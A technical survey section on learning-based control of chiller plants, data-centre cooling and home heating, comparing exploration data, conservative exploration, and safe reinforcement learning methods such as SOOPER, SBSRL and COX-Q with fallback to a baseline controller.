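Part of BCOOLER's improvement came from adjusting the condenser-water temperature, which the baseline had kept constant. BCOOLER usually chose a lower temperature, which made the cooling towers work harder but reduced the chillers' power use by more. The old logs had no examples of this trade-off, so it would have been hard to learn without new data.

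### Limits, safety checks and drift

The team turned the operators' requirements into 59 constraints on the actions and 24 on the readings. BCOOLER could always satisfy the action constraints by leaving out any combination of actions that broke them. The constraints on readings depended on predictions, so BCOOLER could not guarantee that it would meet them.

Site managers could easily recognise a violation, but they had never had to write down every limit in advance. Some of the constraints conflicted, which left BCOOLER with no permitted action. Others ruled out settings that the baseline used. The engineers found these problems by investigating failed control steps and comparing BCOOLER's decisions with the baseline's, then worked with Trane to relax the constraints.

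The building management system ran its own safety checks and could change BCOOLER's actions before passing them to the equipment. These checks did not depend on BCOOLER's model, so they offered some protection if all ten networks were wrong. Control returned to the baseline automatically if BCOOLER exceeded a limit by more than the tolerated amount or found no permitted action. Trane's operators could also take back control at any time.

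The plant changed during the trial as well. Heat exchangers slowly collect scale and dirt, then recover at once when someone cleans them. Engineers also made several changes to the software that carried out BCOOLER's commands. The temperature sensors drifted too. With only one chiller running, the sensor at its outlet should agree with the one in the shared pipe, but the gap between the two readings grew, then changed abruptly when a technician recalibrated the chiller's sensor.

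BCOOLER learned to compensate for sensor errors. In one case, a chiller's sensor read 2 °F higher than the sensor in the shared pipe, where the limit was 45 °F. BCOOLER set the chiller to 47 °F, which brought the shared reading to 45 °F. This saved energy, but it depended on the error staying the same. If a technician corrected the chiller's sensor, the same setting would produce water at 47 °F until the controller adapted. If the shared sensor was the faulty one, the water was already above the limit.

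### Three hours of random variation

In an earlier Google experiment, Lazic, Boutilier and colleagues (2018) deliberately varied the controls before letting a learned controller take over. *Data center cooling using model-predictive control* describes how they controlled the fans and water valves of many dozens of air-handling units on one floor of a large data centre. The existing PID controllers had left plenty of logs, but had kept conditions too steady for the team to use those logs to model how the floor responded to the controls.

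The researchers therefore moved every fan and valve by a small random amount every 30 seconds. Each new setting was

u(next) = u + v, kept between u_min and u_max,

where v was a random number between −Δ and Δ. The value of Δ limited sudden changes that could wear out the equipment. The old logs were still useful, because they showed which range of settings was safe to explore.

Three hours of this gave only 360 time steps, which is very little data for such a large system. The team reduced the number of unknowns by assuming that each reading depends only on nearby units and that units in similar positions behave alike. It then fitted a linear model that uses the previous five time steps. The controller used this model for predictive control of all units together and replanned every 30 seconds.

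To see how much the data mattered, Lazic and colleagues trained the same type of model on three datasets and let each model control the floor for about a day. The costs below combine fan and water use, in arbitrary units, and cover only the times when temperature and pressure were close to their targets.

| Training data | Average cost |
|---|---|
| Three hours of random variation | 110.2 |
| One week of PID logs | 117.9 |
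| Three hours of control by a model that always chose what it currently thought best | 140.4 |

The week of logs contained 56 times as much data as the three hours of random variation, but the controller built from the logs cost 7% more and followed its targets less closely. The likely reason, according to Lazic and colleagues, is that the PID controllers kept the air leaving each unit a fixed number of degrees warmer than the incoming water. A model could therefore predict the air temperature from the water temperature and ignore the fans and valves, much as BCOOLER's first model ignored its actions.

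The 140.4 in the table shows that varying the actions is not enough by itself. That dataset covered a wider range of settings than the PID logs, but a controller that always follows its current best guess never tests the alternatives. Warmer water during the trial explains only part of the high cost. In periods with similar water temperatures and server loads, the controller trained on this dataset still cost at least 18% more than the one trained on random variation.

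Lazic and colleagues also compared their controller with the PID controllers. Their controller's monetary cost was 6% lower when both regulated the same air temperature, and about 9% lower when it regulated the cold aisles directly. The PID controllers were cheaper when the water was cool and the load was light. The new controller ran for about a day in each test, compared with a week for the PID controllers, and the team says a precise estimate would need longer experiments.

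### Later attempts

Later work at Google has moved towards simulators. *The Smart Buildings Control Suite* (Goldfeder, Dean and colleagues, 2024) provides logs from 11 buildings and a physics-based simulator that engineers can adjust to match them. Because this adjustment replays the old controller's actions, only the built-in physics limits the simulator's errors on new actions.

*The Smart Buildings Challenge* (Goldfeder, Rai and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with Google co-authors, describes a contest to build one controller that works in simulated buildings it was not trained on. The contest runs until January 2027, and the organisers plan live trials at four sites afterwards.

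*BuilDyn* (Koch, Krug and colleagues, 2026) reports a simulated test similar to a model unit test. It checked whether models predicted the right direction of temperature change for different heating levels and starting temperatures. A model trained on a year of data from an ordinary controller was right 76% of the time, and one trained on a year of deliberately varied heating was right 96% of the time. A third model, trained on many buildings under ordinary control, was right only 54% of the time, so adding buildings did not make up for the missing variation. The test covered one winter day in one building.

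The same problem occurred in an occupied house in Indiana. *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues, 2025) describes a learning controller trained on a month of heating records in which the thermostat setting hardly changed. Some of the researchers' models predicted temperatures more accurately than the one they deployed, but seemed to greatly underestimate the effect of the heating in a simulated hour at full power. The researchers chose a model that responded more realistically.

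The controller kept learning during its month in the house, but the team did not deliberately vary the heating. Some of the model's parameters drifted to implausible values, and by the end the model treated sunshine as cooling the house. Mulayim and colleagues attribute this to the lack of deliberate variation and to a thermostat that did not always deliver the heating the controller had planned.

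Adjusted for the weather, the controller's energy use was 20.9% lower than the baseline's (95% confidence interval 2.6% to 38.3%). However, the house averaged 18.3 °C instead of 19.9 °C, and the occupants reported discomfort three times. Adjusting for indoor temperature as well reduced the saving to 8.0%. A conventional predictive controller, whose training data included regular night-time setbacks, saved 11.3% on the same measure, but the difference between the two controllers was not statistically significant.

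Ali, Rehman and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Valves*, had similar trouble with a simulator that made predictions by looking up similar records in hotel logs. Energy use rose in the logs as the cooling valves opened, but on 26 of 45 units in the simulator it fell as the valves opened. For some rooms, the simulator also reproduced the link between hot rooms and open valves instead of the cooling effect of opening a valve.

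The team has replaced the simulator with a policy that learns every night from recorded transitions. The team considers these records always correct about cause and effect. So far the system has run only in shadow mode, logging recommendations without carrying them out. The old controller still chooses every action, so each night's new data has the same gaps as the old logs. A planned pilot, in which the policy and the old controller would alternate days, would start to fill those gaps.

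### What the new data cost

| Project | What the team added to the logs | Main risk | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| BCOOLER | Three months of its own control on alternate days at each site, with 5% exploratory steps | Wrong predictions about limits | Pessimistic filter, the building's own checks, return to the baseline |
| Google data centre, 2018 | Three hours of random variation | Overheating or equipment wear during the variation | Safe ranges taken from the logs, small steps |
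| House in Indiana | A month of live learning without deliberate variation | Discomfort from a poor model | Minimum setting of 17 °C |
| Hotels | Recommendations in shadow mode | None to the building so far | The old controller keeps control |

Random variation was the quickest way to get useful data, and the team could easily limit its risk by fixing the range and step size beforehand. But three hours of random variation cover only a narrow range of weather and server loads, and Lazic and colleagues note that long-term operation may need further exploration for rare conditions and drift. BCOOLER took months and used a learned model for control on half the days, but it collected data across changing weather and under the conditions its own policy created.

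Live learning in the house put the occupants at risk, and the controller still collected little of the information it needed. A few planned changes to the heating, within limits the occupants had agreed to, might have given it more useful data. For the server room, the 2018 experiment is the closest example to follow. The owner could make small random changes to the fan speed in mild weather, keeping the temperature well below 27 °C, and would then have to repeat the test as the weather warms.

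## Learning online with the baseline as a fallback

BCOOLER retrained every day after it took over the chiller plants, and the old controller took back command when a plant was in danger of breaking a limit. Engineers set the tolerances for that handover by judgement. Other researchers have tried to derive the handover rule, so that a learner can start from the logs and explore the real plant with some guarantee about the harm it does. Some of their methods cap how much return the learner may lose, and others cap how often it may break a safety limit.

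### A budget of lost performance

In *conservative exploration*, a learner may try any policy as long as its running total stays close to what the baseline would have earned. Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, require the policies π₁, …, π_k of the first k episodes to satisfy

J(π₁) + … + J(π_k) ≥ (1 − α) · k · J(π_b),

where α is the share of the baseline's return that the owner is willing to lose. Before each episode, the learner picks the policy that would do best in the most favourable plant the data still allow. It then makes a pessimistic estimate of the running total. If the total would still meet the condition, the learner runs the new policy. Otherwise it runs the baseline, and the baseline's data improve the model too.

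Suppose the owner scales the rewards so that the baseline earns 100 a day and the worst possible day earns 0. With α = 0.05, the condition allows one day that earns nothing after 19 days under the baseline, because 1,900 is exactly 95% of the 2,000 that the baseline would earn in 20 days. After 190 baseline days, it allows ten such days in a row. The servers might overheat on every one of them, so the condition protects the owner's average return but not the equipment. It also depends on how the rewards are scaled. If the return is the negative of the electricity used, and the baseline earns −100 a day, the right-hand side is −95 a day, and the learner must use at least 5% less electricity than the baseline from the first day.

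A bad day also leaves the room hot. Garcelon and colleagues point out that running the baseline from there may not rebuild the budget at once, since the baseline starts from a worse position than it would have reached by itself. Their analysis assumes that every policy eventually takes the plant from any state to any other, so it doesn't cover permanent damage such as a burnt-out server.

Daoudi and colleagues check the same condition without a dynamics model. Their algorithm, COPTIMIST, reweights earlier runs by importance sampling to get a conservative estimate of each policy's return. They prove that the return lost by running the baseline as a precaution grows only with the logarithm of the number of episodes. Halving α at least doubles their bound on this loss. The proof requires every candidate policy to overlap with the mixture of policies already run, so the method could not start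 from a deterministic baseline.

### Choosing which actions to try

A simpler plan is to run a fixed, slightly randomized version of the baseline for a while, then learn offline from the new records. In *Safe Data Collection for Offline and Online Policy Learning*, Zhu and Kveton (2021) study how to collect the most informative data while limiting the loss of reward. They require the logging policy to earn at least a fraction α of the baseline's reward for any action rewards between 0 and 1. Without more information about the rewards, each action must keep at least α times its probability under the baseline, because it could be the only action that earns anything.

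Zhu and Kveton give an example with three actions, which the baseline takes 10%, 30% and 60% of the time, and set α to 0.8. The usual approach mixes the baseline with uniformly random actions. The most random mixture that meets the requirement follows the baseline 55% of the time, which gives probabilities of 20.5%, 31.5% and 48%. Zhu and Kveton instead keep 80% of each original probability (8%, 24% and 48%) and add the remaining 20% to the rarest action until it equals the next rarest, then split what is left equally between the two. The result is 26%, 26% and 48%. Collecting 100 records of the rarest action takes about 385 steps this way, compared with 488 under the mixture. They prove that no policy meeting the requirement can give the rarest action a higher probability.

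If the baseline always runs the fans fast, the improvement comes from choosing how often to try the other speeds. Suppose there are three speeds and α is 0.95. A common recipe is to follow the baseline 95% of the time and pick among all three speeds at random otherwise, so medium and slow get about 1.7% each. Some of those random picks are fast, which leaves part of the allowance unused. The best policy gives medium and slow 2.5% each. With one step every five minutes, that is about seven trials a day for each of these speeds instead of five.

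Knowing something about the rewards lets the owner explore more. If engineers know that the reward with slow fans is at least half the best possible reward with fast fans, the owner can run the fans slowly 10% of the time instead of 5% and still keep 95% of the reward. But the theory treats each decision as independent, so it doesn't cover heat that builds up over several steps. Isolated slow steps can show how strong the fans' effect is, but not what happens after an hour of slow fans.

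### How SOOPER decides when to hand back control

SOOPER, a method from Wendl and colleagues, limits safety costs and decides at every step whether the learner may continue. It starts with a *prior policy*, a cautious policy that the owner trusts. This can be the old controller or a policy trained on its logs or in a simulator. The method repeats four steps:

1. Fit a set of plausible dynamics models to all data so far, with a central prediction and an uncertainty σ for each state and action.
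2. Estimate, pessimistically, the future cost of taking an action a now and following the prior policy afterwards.
3. Train a new policy in a simulated world built from the central prediction.
4. Run the new policy on the real plant for one episode, handing over to the prior when the cost estimate requires it.

The pessimistic estimate in step 2 is

Q_c(s, a) = expected discounted sum of (c + λ·σ),

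where c is the ordinary cost and λ sets the penalty for uncertainty. Finding the worst plausible model directly would be intractable. The penalty avoids that search, and with a large enough λ the estimate is at least as high as the cost in the worst model.

On the real plant, the new policy's action goes ahead at step t only if

discounted cost so far + γᵗ · Q_c(s, a) < d,

where d is the budget for the episode. If the sum reaches d, the prior policy takes over, and the proof has it keep control until the episode ends.

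The simulation in step 3 ends when this switch would happen. The learner then receives a final reward equal to a pessimistic estimate of what the prior would earn from there. If the new policy has earned 40 by then and the estimate is 30, the total is 70, so a route that earns 85 without triggering the switch is better. The learner can therefore use ordinary reinforcement learning without a separate constraint. A bonus for visiting uncertain states makes it explore, and the switching rule stops it on the real plant if the uncertainty is too great.

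When Wendl and colleagues removed these early endings, the learner got no signal that its plans would trigger the prior, and its costs stayed high on the two tasks they tested. With the early endings, costs fell and the prior took over less often as training went on.

### An episode with a budget of 10

Suppose each minute the server room spends above the temperature limit has a cost of 1, γ is 0.99 and the budget d is 10. The table shows one episode in which the room is too warm at minutes 18, 37, 38 and 40.

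| Minute | Cost so far | Estimated future cost | Future cost, discounted to the start | Sum | In control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | New policy |
| 20 | 0.8 | 6.0 | 4.9 | 5.7 | New policy |
| 40 | 2.2 | 10.0 | 6.7 | 8.9 | New policy |
| 41 | 2.9 | 12.0 | 7.9 | 10.8 | Prior policy |

At minute 41, the new policy proposes to slow the fans again, and the sum would exceed 10. Handing over to the prior now keeps the expected total within the budget, because the check one minute earlier covered the cost of one more action by the new policy followed by the prior for the rest of the episode. One unit of the estimated 10 has now been incurred, so the prior's expected cost from here should be at most about 9.1. Discounted to the start and added to the 2.9 already incurred, this again comes to 8.9.

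Suppose 5 of the 12 units estimated at minute 41 were a penalty for uncertainty. If data from later episodes reduce the penalty to 2, the estimate for the same action falls to 9 and the sum is 8.8, so the new policy may proceed. As the model improves, the new policy can act more often under the same budget.

Because of the discount, a policy on a plant that runs without a break can stay within the budget and still overheat the room indefinitely. For example, a policy that keeps the room cool for 230 minutes and then overheats it every minute after that has a discounted cost of 9.9, which is within the budget. The owner could restart the count every hour, but the prior would then have to be safe from the states the learner has produced by the start of each hour.

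A budget of zero doesn't work either, because costs are never negative. Their sum can never be below zero, so the prior would stay in control forever. An owner with a hard limit of 27 °C could attach the cost to a warning level such as 26 °C and allow a small budget, although this still limits only an average.

### The safety theorem and its assumptions

Wendl and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected discounted cost is at most d in every episode, including the first. The theorem assumes a prior policy that meets the budget from the usual starting states in every model that is plausible at the outset. It also assumes calibrated uncertainty, meaning the true plant always lies within the models' error bands at every state and action. The owner must know how sharply the plant's response, the reward and the cost can change between similar states, and how complicated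 the dynamics can be. The noise must be Gaussian and independent from step to step.

The theorem also fixes the penalty weight at

λ = C · (γ / (1 − γ)) · (1 + √n) · β / σ_w,

where n is the number of state variables, β is the width of the error bands, σ_w is the size of the noise and C depends on the largest cost. With four state variables, γ = 0.99, β = 2, noise of 0.1 °C and C = 1, λ is 5,940. If the prior's ordinary cost is 4, the uncertainty penalty must stay below 6 over the whole episode. The model's uncertainty would then have to average about 0.00001 °C, which no room model could achieve.

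In the experiments, the researchers chose the weight λ themselves and measured uncertainty by disagreement among neural networks. In one test, larger weights made the policy keep to the budget more reliably but lowered its performance. The proof shows why the switching rule works, but an owner would have to choose λ before the first live episode with no guarantee that it was high enough.

A second theorem states that the learner's total shortfall from the best safe policy grows more slowly than the number of episodes, if the dynamics are simple enough to learn. The theorem requires the prior to choose its actions partly at random. For one action between −1 and 1, the bound contains a factor of exp(2/s²), where s is the standard deviation of the prior's actions before they are clipped to this range. This factor is about 3,000 for s = 0.5 and about 7 × 10⁸⁶ for s = 0.1. A deterministic baseline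 makes it infinite, so the theorem gives no useful bound on how quickly such a plant's controller would improve. The safety proof does not depend on this randomness.

### Simulations and a race car

Wendl and colleagues first trained prior policies in simulators with slightly wrong physics, then had SOOPER continue training with the correct physics. In one of the five tasks, the first simulator left out how a race car's tyres interact with the ground. SOOPER stayed within the budget throughout training on all five tasks, and it did at least as well as any other method that started from the same priors and stayed within the budget. Each result comes from five training runs, with costs averaged over 128 trajectories, so the averages could hide a few trajectories with very high costs.

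The fallback affected learning as well as safety. In one test, a simulated robot had to reach a target half as large as the one its prior policy had trained on. Learners that trained their new policy from scratch failed within 200 episodes. With a simple braking rule as the fallback, the robot stayed within its limits but learned more slowly than with SOOPER, which fell back on the prior policy.

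In the test closest to this report's question, the researchers trained a prior on recorded data alone, using 2 million steps of a navigation task, MOPO's uncertainty penalty and a cost constraint. SOOPER then improved on the prior within the budget and outperformed the other methods. At one record every five minutes, 2 million steps would take 19 years to collect.

The hardware test needed much less. A remote-controlled race car, steered 60 times a second, had to reach a goal behind three tyres. Starting from a prior trained in a simulator, SOOPER roughly doubled the return and stayed within the cost limit, on average over five runs. In a second version, the prior came from 25,000 recorded steps, about ten minutes of driving, and SOOPER again improved on it within the limit. The cost was the car's kinetic energy when it hit an obstacle, so a gentle touch added little to it. The car could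 also be reset before each attempt, which isn't possible with a server room. Wendl and colleagues list learning without resets and limits that apply to particular states as open problems.

The researchers also added random disturbances of up to 0.25 to actions that range from −1 to 1, which violates the theorem's noise assumption. SOOPER still kept to the budget on all the simulated tasks. This is encouraging for small departures from the theory, but unfamiliar states pose a different problem for a learner.

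### When the baseline cannot rescue the plant

A controller may have a perfect safety record because it always keeps the plant out of dangerous states. Its record then provides little evidence of how well it would recover if another policy put the plant in one.

Without noise, the first plant from the linear example follows x′ = 1.2x + 0.5u, with a target of 24 °C. The fans can run at most one unit above their normal setting. Suppose the baseline changes the fan setting by at most 0.25 units every five minutes to protect the motors. This limit hardly matters in normal operation, since the temperature barely changes. But it matters if a learned policy hands control to the baseline when the room is at 26 °C and the fans are at their normal setting. Switching straight to full speed would cool the room from the first step, but the baseline takes 20 minutes to get there. By then the room is at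 26.6 °C, too warm for the fans to bring it back down, and it passes 27 °C an hour after the handover.

| How the fallback uses the fans | Fan setting at handover | Warmest room it can rescue |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed at once | Any | 26.5 °C |
| Gradual increase | Normal | 25.9 °C |
| Gradual increase | One unit slower than normal | 24.4 °C |

With slow fans, this baseline can barely prevent a violation starting from 24.4 °C, even though that temperature does not look alarming. An alarm that returns control to the baseline at 26 °C would come far too late. The state is safe-but-infeasible only with respect to this baseline, because a better controller could still prevent the violation.

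SOOPER's rule allows for a baseline that can't recover from every state. It estimates the cost the baseline would incur from the states the learner reaches, so with a correct model it would hand over before the room got too warm for the baseline. The improvement is smaller as a result. Wendl and colleagues explain that, if the baseline incurs more cost than the optimal policy in some states, SOOPER converges to the best policy from which the baseline can always take over.

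A wrong model is the more serious problem. Logs from the gentle baseline contain no such rescues, and the networks may all make the same false prediction, as in the earlier ensemble, where every model predicted that slower fans would cool the room. This error makes slow fans look attractive and also keeps the estimated cost of handing over near zero at any temperature, so the switch does not trigger.

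A *recovery check* simulates the baseline from the state an action would lead to, in every plausible model, and rejects the action if any simulation breaks the limit. Here too, the plausible models should cover the range of fan effects that physics allows. The owner can also test recovery on the plant by letting the rooms warm slightly on a mild day, handing control back to the baseline, and measuring how quickly the temperature falls.

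A *predictive safety filter* searches for its own backup plan. It lets an action through only if some later sequence of actions would, under every plausible model, keep the plant within the limit and bring it to a region where a known controller can hold it indefinitely. If it finds no such plan for the proposed action, it substitutes the closest action that has one.

If the server-room fans can change speed instantly, the filter only has to keep the next reading at or below 26.5 °C, the warmest temperature that full speed can hold in every plausible model. In the worst case, this requires 1.2x + 0.5u ≤ 2.5. The learner may then run the fans up to 1.4 units slower than normal at 25.5 °C and up to 0.2 units slower at 26 °C, but at 26.4 °C it must run them at least 0.76 units faster than normal. Unlike an average budget, these limits apply at every step. Noise would require a further margin.

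Wendl and colleagues note that such filters and related planning methods are not guaranteed to reach the best policy. These methods also have to solve an optimisation problem at every step, which is a burden for a car that acts every 17 milliseconds but less so for a cooling plant, which has minutes. A filter also cannot supply knowledge of the plant, so if the true fan effect lies outside the assumed range, both its rescue plan and its final safe region may be wrong.

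### Other methods from 2026

Some of the researchers behind SOOPER also contributed to a method that doesn't use the handover. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue that penalties like SOOPER's can be too cautious and that its exploration bonus needs careful tuning. Their method, SBSRL, samples many models and looks for a policy whose expected cost in every model stays below the budget minus a margin. It maximises the return in the average model, but the policy must also visit enough uncertain states. This requirement has no effect if the policy with the highest return already visits enough of them. Exploration stops when no safe policy does.

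SBSRL needs at least one policy that is safe, with some margin, in every model that is plausible at the start. Vignola and colleagues prove that, given such a policy, SBSRL stays within the budget in every episode with high probability and ends with a nearly optimal policy. This final policy is nearly optimal only among those the learner can reach from the initial safe policies by gradual changes that are all safe. If a better policy can be reached only through unsafe ones, SBSRL would not find it.

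The proof works if at least one sample is close to the true plant everywhere. The number of samples needed for this grows roughly as exp(n·(B²/2 + φ)), where n is the number of state variables, B bounds the error of the initial model, and φ measures how rarely a random sample comes close. With B = 2 and φ = 1, a 95% chance of getting such a sample takes about 490,000 samples for four variables and about 10⁵⁹ for the 45 readings of the race car in the hardware test. Vignola and colleagues report that far fewer are enough in practice.

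In two simulated tasks, SBSRL stayed within the budget in every episode, while a version that checked only the average model exceeded it in both tasks. On the race car, the team did three training runs, starting from recorded real trajectories. SBSRL improved on its initial policy and stayed within the budget. The version based on average estimates had higher costs. These tests support checking many models instead of one, but SBSRL has no second controller to interrupt a policy during an episode if all the sampled models are wrong.

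*Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (Li, Kooij and Spaan, 2026) presents COX-Q, a method that has no trusted policy to fall back on and does involve violations. COX-Q estimates return and cost from experience. When the two conflict, it looks for exploratory actions that improve both, and it takes smaller exploratory steps when the predicted cost approaches the limit. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this does not control the cost effectively while the estimates are still poor, especially early in training.

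In each of three simulated driving tasks, COX-Q caused between 1,123 and 1,794 collisions and off-road events during training, not counting the first 5,120 of 512,000 steps. An older method, CAL, caused fewer on all three tasks. But COX-Q's final policies were safer, with 12 collisions in 2,000 test drives at an intersection, compared with CAL's 23. Accepting more crashes in training for a safer final policy can be worthwhile in a simulator, where crashes do no real damage.

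| Method | Trusted policy at the start | What it limits during learning | Does it need violations? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative exploration | The baseline | Lost return | No, but it doesn't track them |
| SOOPER | One that meets the budget in every plausible model | Expected cost per episode | No |
| SBSRL | One that meets the budget with a margin in every plausible model | Expected cost per episode | No |
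| COX-Q | None | Average cost, once its estimates are accurate | Yes, it learns costs from them |

The "no" for SOOPER depends on how the learner gets its cost signal. The basic version of the theorem assumes a known cost formula, but the practical version learns the cost from data. If the log contained no violations, the practical version would have the same problem as the offline cost critics, and only the uncertainty penalty could trigger the handover. The server room's owner can avoid this problem by writing the temperature limit into the software.
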